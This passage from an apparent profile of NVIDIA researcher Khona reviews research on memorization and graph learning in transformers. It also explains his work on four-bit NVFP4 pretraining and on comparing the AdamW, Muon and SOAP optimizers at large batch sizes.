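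Some passages seemed to be forgotten during training but came back later, although the model had not seen them again. The researchers could also bring such passages back by adding a little random noise to the weights and keeping the best of 200 attempts. The same procedure didn't work for passages that the model had never memorized. Asking the unaltered model 200 times with more randomness in its choices didn't work either. A developer who checks only whether a model can recite private text might therefore miss text that it still stores. Duan and colleagues suggest checking the probability the model gives to the passage, which is unusually high for these hidden memories.

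They propose that a memorized passage acts as a stable point that the model tends to return to as training disturbs its weights. This resembles an attractor, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The model may also have seen some passages more than once, because the researchers removed only passages that shared 30 or more tokens in a row with other training text, which leaves reworded copies in place. One of their examples is an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, and such messages tend to circulate in many slightly different versions.

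### Do the results carry over to larger models?

A two-layer transformer that has learned one small graph may have little in common with a language model trained on much of the internet. Nishi and colleagues argued that an editing method that fails even on a simple task shouldn't be trusted on large models. That is a good reason to use toy tasks to find faults, but it doesn't mean that what succeeds on a toy task will also succeed on a large model.

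Later studies strongly support the idea that transformers can learn a map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used a star-shaped graph with many long arms. Given the tip of an arm, the model had to write the route from the center, so it had to choose the right arm at the first step. It learned every link individually and saw complete routes for only some arms, yet it found the routes along the others, even in very large graphs.

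The model's embeddings reflected the distance between nodes that had never appeared together, so it could pick the right arm with a single comparison. If it had stored the links as a plain list, it would have had to chain many lookups before taking its first step, which is extremely hard to learn. This use of distance is very close to the mechanism that Khona and colleagues had found. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also suggest that storing facts this way may make them harder to edit, citing representation shattering as an example. They note that the evidence for this kind of reasoning is still limited to symbolic tasks.

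In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), larger models came close to 100% accuracy in judging whether two nodes of a grid were connected, but making the model larger didn't help on graphs made of separate chains. This is probably because a grid, like a map, fits naturally into a few dimensions.

Searching a graph that first appears in the prompt is a different problem, because the model can't rely on a graph it learned in training. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers could learn to do this if the training data ruled out shortcuts. For each node, the model computed a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer expanded that set. But larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters or having the model write out its steps didn't remove the difficulty.

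In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about models that write out their search. They study depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, then backs up and tries another. For a graph with $N$ nodes and many links, they prove that a one-layer transformer needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. Khona's one-layer model could still succeed because it had memorized its graph and didn't have to read the links from the prompt. With $k \geq 3$ layers, a transformer can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers.

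Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer model can learn depth-first search through training and then use it on new graphs. Their proof assumes carefully chosen examples and an idealized form of training, so it shows that transformers are able to learn this kind of search, but not that ordinary training will teach it to them.

Some failures of planning come from the way models are trained. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) describes standard transformers as reliable on routes they saw in training but weak on new ones. These models learn to predict one token at a time, as Khona's did. When the prompt contains a star-shaped graph, a model trained this way is shown the correct route so far at each step. After the first step it only has to follow the arm, so it never learns how to choose one. In *How Transformers Learn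 to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained to predict several tokens ahead solved the star-graph task. They also did better on a number puzzle and on logic problems.

Khona's prediction about longer chains has held up in small models. When Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, it could look 13 and 14 steps ahead but no further. The prediction remains unsettled for large models, which now write chains of reasoning far longer than any in these experiments but are also trained on long chains. A fair test would need a large model whose developers know the length of the longest chain in its training data.

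## What does he work on at NVIDIA, and what has he said about AI?

Khona's published work at NVIDIA covers how to do the arithmetic of pretraining with fewer bits and how to choose the optimizer. He contributed to several reports on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open language models, and was first author of a large July 2026 study of optimizers.

### Training with four-bit numbers

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) credits Khona under "Numerics, Evaluations". *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) groups its contributors by task and lists him under NVFP4, not under pretraining or architecture. *Nemotron 3 Super*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (all 2026) name him in long alphabetical lists that give no roles.

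The NVFP4 format stores each number in four bits instead of the 16 bits more commonly used in training. Four bits can represent only a handful of values, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that adjusts those values to the block's range. The advantage is speed, since NVIDIA's GB300 chip can do three times as many four-bit operations per second as eight-bit ones.

Rounding errors can build up. Suppose a gradient is 2.25 and the nearest available values are 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, losing 0.25 each time. NVIDIA's recipe rounds gradients at random, here to 2 three quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise, so the errors average out. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the network in higher precision. In the Nemotron 3 tests, the recipe raised the training loss by less than 1% in a model with 30 billion weights and by less than 0.6% in a larger one.

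Such training can be fragile. The loss of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, started to climb twice. The first time, after about 8 trillion tokens, the team traced the problem to a change they had made to save time, which was to add up the gradients of the output layer in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. They went back to an earlier copy of the model and undid the change. They never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching from NVFP4 to 16-bit numbers didn't help, so they began shrinking the step size early and ended the training at 20 trillion tokens.

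### Three ways to turn a gradient into a step

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones.

AdamW treats each weight separately. It keeps a running average $m$ of the weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the gradient's square. Leaving out a small term that pulls weights toward zero, the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

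where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

But the weights of a layer form a matrix $W$ and act together. Muon therefore works on the whole matrix. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient matrix, which it can split into separate directions, each with its own strength: $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strengths, and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions. Muon sets all the strengths to one, which makes the update orthogonal:

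$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top$$

SOAP applies AdamW's rule from a different angle. It tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient matrix $G$ vary together, and from this computes two rotations, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. It rotates the gradient so that its main directions line up with the entries of the matrix, applies the rule to each entry, and rotates the result back:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}(Q_L^\top G\,Q_R)\,Q_R^\top$$

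A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose the first gradient of a layer with two inputs and two outputs is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 2\\ 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies its two inputs by 5 in the direction where they rise together and by 1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. On the first step, AdamW in effect divides each entry by its own size, which turns all four entries into ones. Muon and SOAP both produce the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

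| Update | Strength when inputs move together | Strength when inputs move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient itself | 5 | 1 |
| AdamW | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 |
| SOAP | 1 | 1 |

AdamW has lost the weaker direction, while Muon and SOAP learn equally from both. Muon and SOAP give the same result here because there are no earlier gradients. Later in training, SOAP also uses past gradients to set its rotations and the size of each step. This takes much more memory. AdamW stores two running averages per weight and Muon stores one, while SOAP stores two, plus four more matrices for every layer.

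### Why very large batches are hard

Each training step updates a model's weights once, using the gradient averaged over a batch of tokens. Larger batches let a developer divide the work among more chips, and the chips spend less of their time exchanging results.

The drawback of a larger batch is that the model takes fewer steps. With a trillion tokens of text, a batch of 25 million tokens allows 40,000 steps and a batch of 100 million only 10,000. Averaging over more tokens makes the gradient less noisy, so each step can be longer. Khona and colleagues scaled step length with the square root of batch size, so quadrupling the batch doubled the length of each step. A quarter as many steps at twice the length cover half the distance, so each step has to be better aimed. Beyond some batch size, the extra tokens are largely wasted.

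Most of the models in the study are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. One model sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts. In a batch of 100 million tokens, the average expert therefore processes about 6 million, while the shared parts of the model process all 100 million and bear most of the strain.

### The instability in SOAP

SOAP became unstable when Khona and colleagues first tried it with large batches. In a model with 621 million weights, the gradients began to swing and the loss spiked soon afterwards, but the model recovered. A model with 8 billion weights did not recover, and ended up much worse than it did with AdamW.

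They traced the problem to the rotations. Computing these takes a lot of computation, so the original SOAP code does it only about every ten steps, and it leaves out the newest gradient when it does. Gradients change quickly early in training, especially when each step is long, so rotations based on old gradients no longer line up with the current gradients, and the optimizer steps in poor directions.

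When the researchers recomputed the rotations at every step and included the newest gradient, SOAP's loss fell to about the level of Muon's. Recomputing at every step without the newest gradient wasn't enough.

They also adopted a method that Wu Lin and colleagues published in 2025 for tracking how rows and columns vary together. The usual method records the squares of the gradient's strengths. If the strongest direction is 1,000 times as strong as the weakest, the recorded values differ by a factor of a million, and rounding errors can be larger than the smallest values. Under idealized assumptions, Lin's method records the strengths themselves, so the values differ by a factor of only 1,000. In a 30-billion-weight model, it reduced the remaining spikes and lowered the loss a little further. Khona and colleagues call the combined version KL-SOAP.

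### What the large runs found

The main comparison between AdamW and Muon used two models that mix attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running state forward like a recurrent network. One has 30 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion weights, uses 8 billion per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. For the larger batches, the researchers started with 2 million tokens and doubled the batch size in stages. The table gives the scores in percent.

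| Test | 30B, AdamW, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 25M | 30B, Muon, 50M | 30B, Muon, 75M | 72B, AdamW, 25M | 72B, Muon, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Maths average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
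| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

The 30-billion-weight model did about as well with Muon as with AdamW, or better, even with three times the batch size. Its scores stayed roughly steady as the batch grew, and fell on MMLU-Pro, so they don't support the paper's claim that Muon keeps improving with larger batches. Steady scores are still valuable to developers, because a larger batch lets them use more chips at once.

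With Muon, the 72-billion-weight model did clearly better at coding and clearly worse at maths, but some of this is probably chance. When the researchers trained the same model with Muon again, using eight-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, its maths average rose from 80.8 to 83.2. There is no obvious reason why lower precision would make a model better at maths, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

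The tests with 100 million tokens compared Muon with KL-SOAP on a different 30-billion-weight model, which used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Training was stable with both, and KL-SOAP had a slightly lower loss for most of it. Khona and colleagues recommend KL-SOAP wherever memory isn't a constraint, but they did not test it on the 72-billion-weight model.

The evidence that AdamW fails at large batches is weaker. At 50 million tokens, the longer steps and gradual increase in batch size that had worked for Muon didn't help AdamW. But the researchers didn't retune AdamW's other settings, including how quickly its running averages discount old gradients. They attribute the failure to one of those averages, $v$, becoming badly calibrated when the gradient is less noisy. Retuning is therefore the obvious thing to try, but they leave it to future work. They also didn't tune $\epsilon$ for any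 of the optimizers or work out how the best batch size depends on model size.

### Do the gains last in larger models?

Poorly tuned baselines are a common problem in this field. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast. Researchers had claimed about the same speedup for many new optimizers.

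The Stanford team tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Muon and SOAP were among the fastest, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens in the smallest models and about 1.1 times as many in the largest. If that trend continued, Muon and SOAP would have little advantage at 72 billion weights.

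Khona's results don't settle whether it does, because he and his colleagues report losses and test scores, not how many more tokens a carefully tuned AdamW would need. The two studies also used very different batch sizes. Wen and colleagues used batches of about 0.4 million tokens or more, and they suspect that another group found Muon less impressive because that group used smaller batches. If so, the best reason to use Muon or SOAP in a very large model may be that they tolerate large batches, even if they save few tokens at ordinary batch sizes.

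Other developers have already used Muon to train open models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5, according to an April 2026 NVIDIA blog post listed under Khona's name. NVIDIA reports there that training with Muon is about 2% slower than with AdamW for Kimi K2 and 4% slower for a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, not counting Muon's own calculations as useful work. AdamW's work can be divided among chips at any point, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, so NVIDIA's software keeps the slowdown small by giving each chip complete layers to update.

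### His public statements on AI

Khona has said very little in public about AI beyond his technical work. In the impact statement of the 2024 graph-navigation paper, he and his coauthors wrote that they hoped such research would lead to more reliable and interpretable systems. The conference, ICML, required an impact statement from every paper. In May 2025 he joked on Bluesky that attractors in artificial networks outdo those in brains.

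He has no known talk, interview or post discussing AI risk, safety policy or regulation, and his work at NVIDIA doesn't show what he thinks about them. The Nemotron 3 white paper lists a separate group of contributors for evaluation, safety and release, and he isn't in it. His work on making training faster and more stable is compatible with almost any opinion about how quickly AI should advance.
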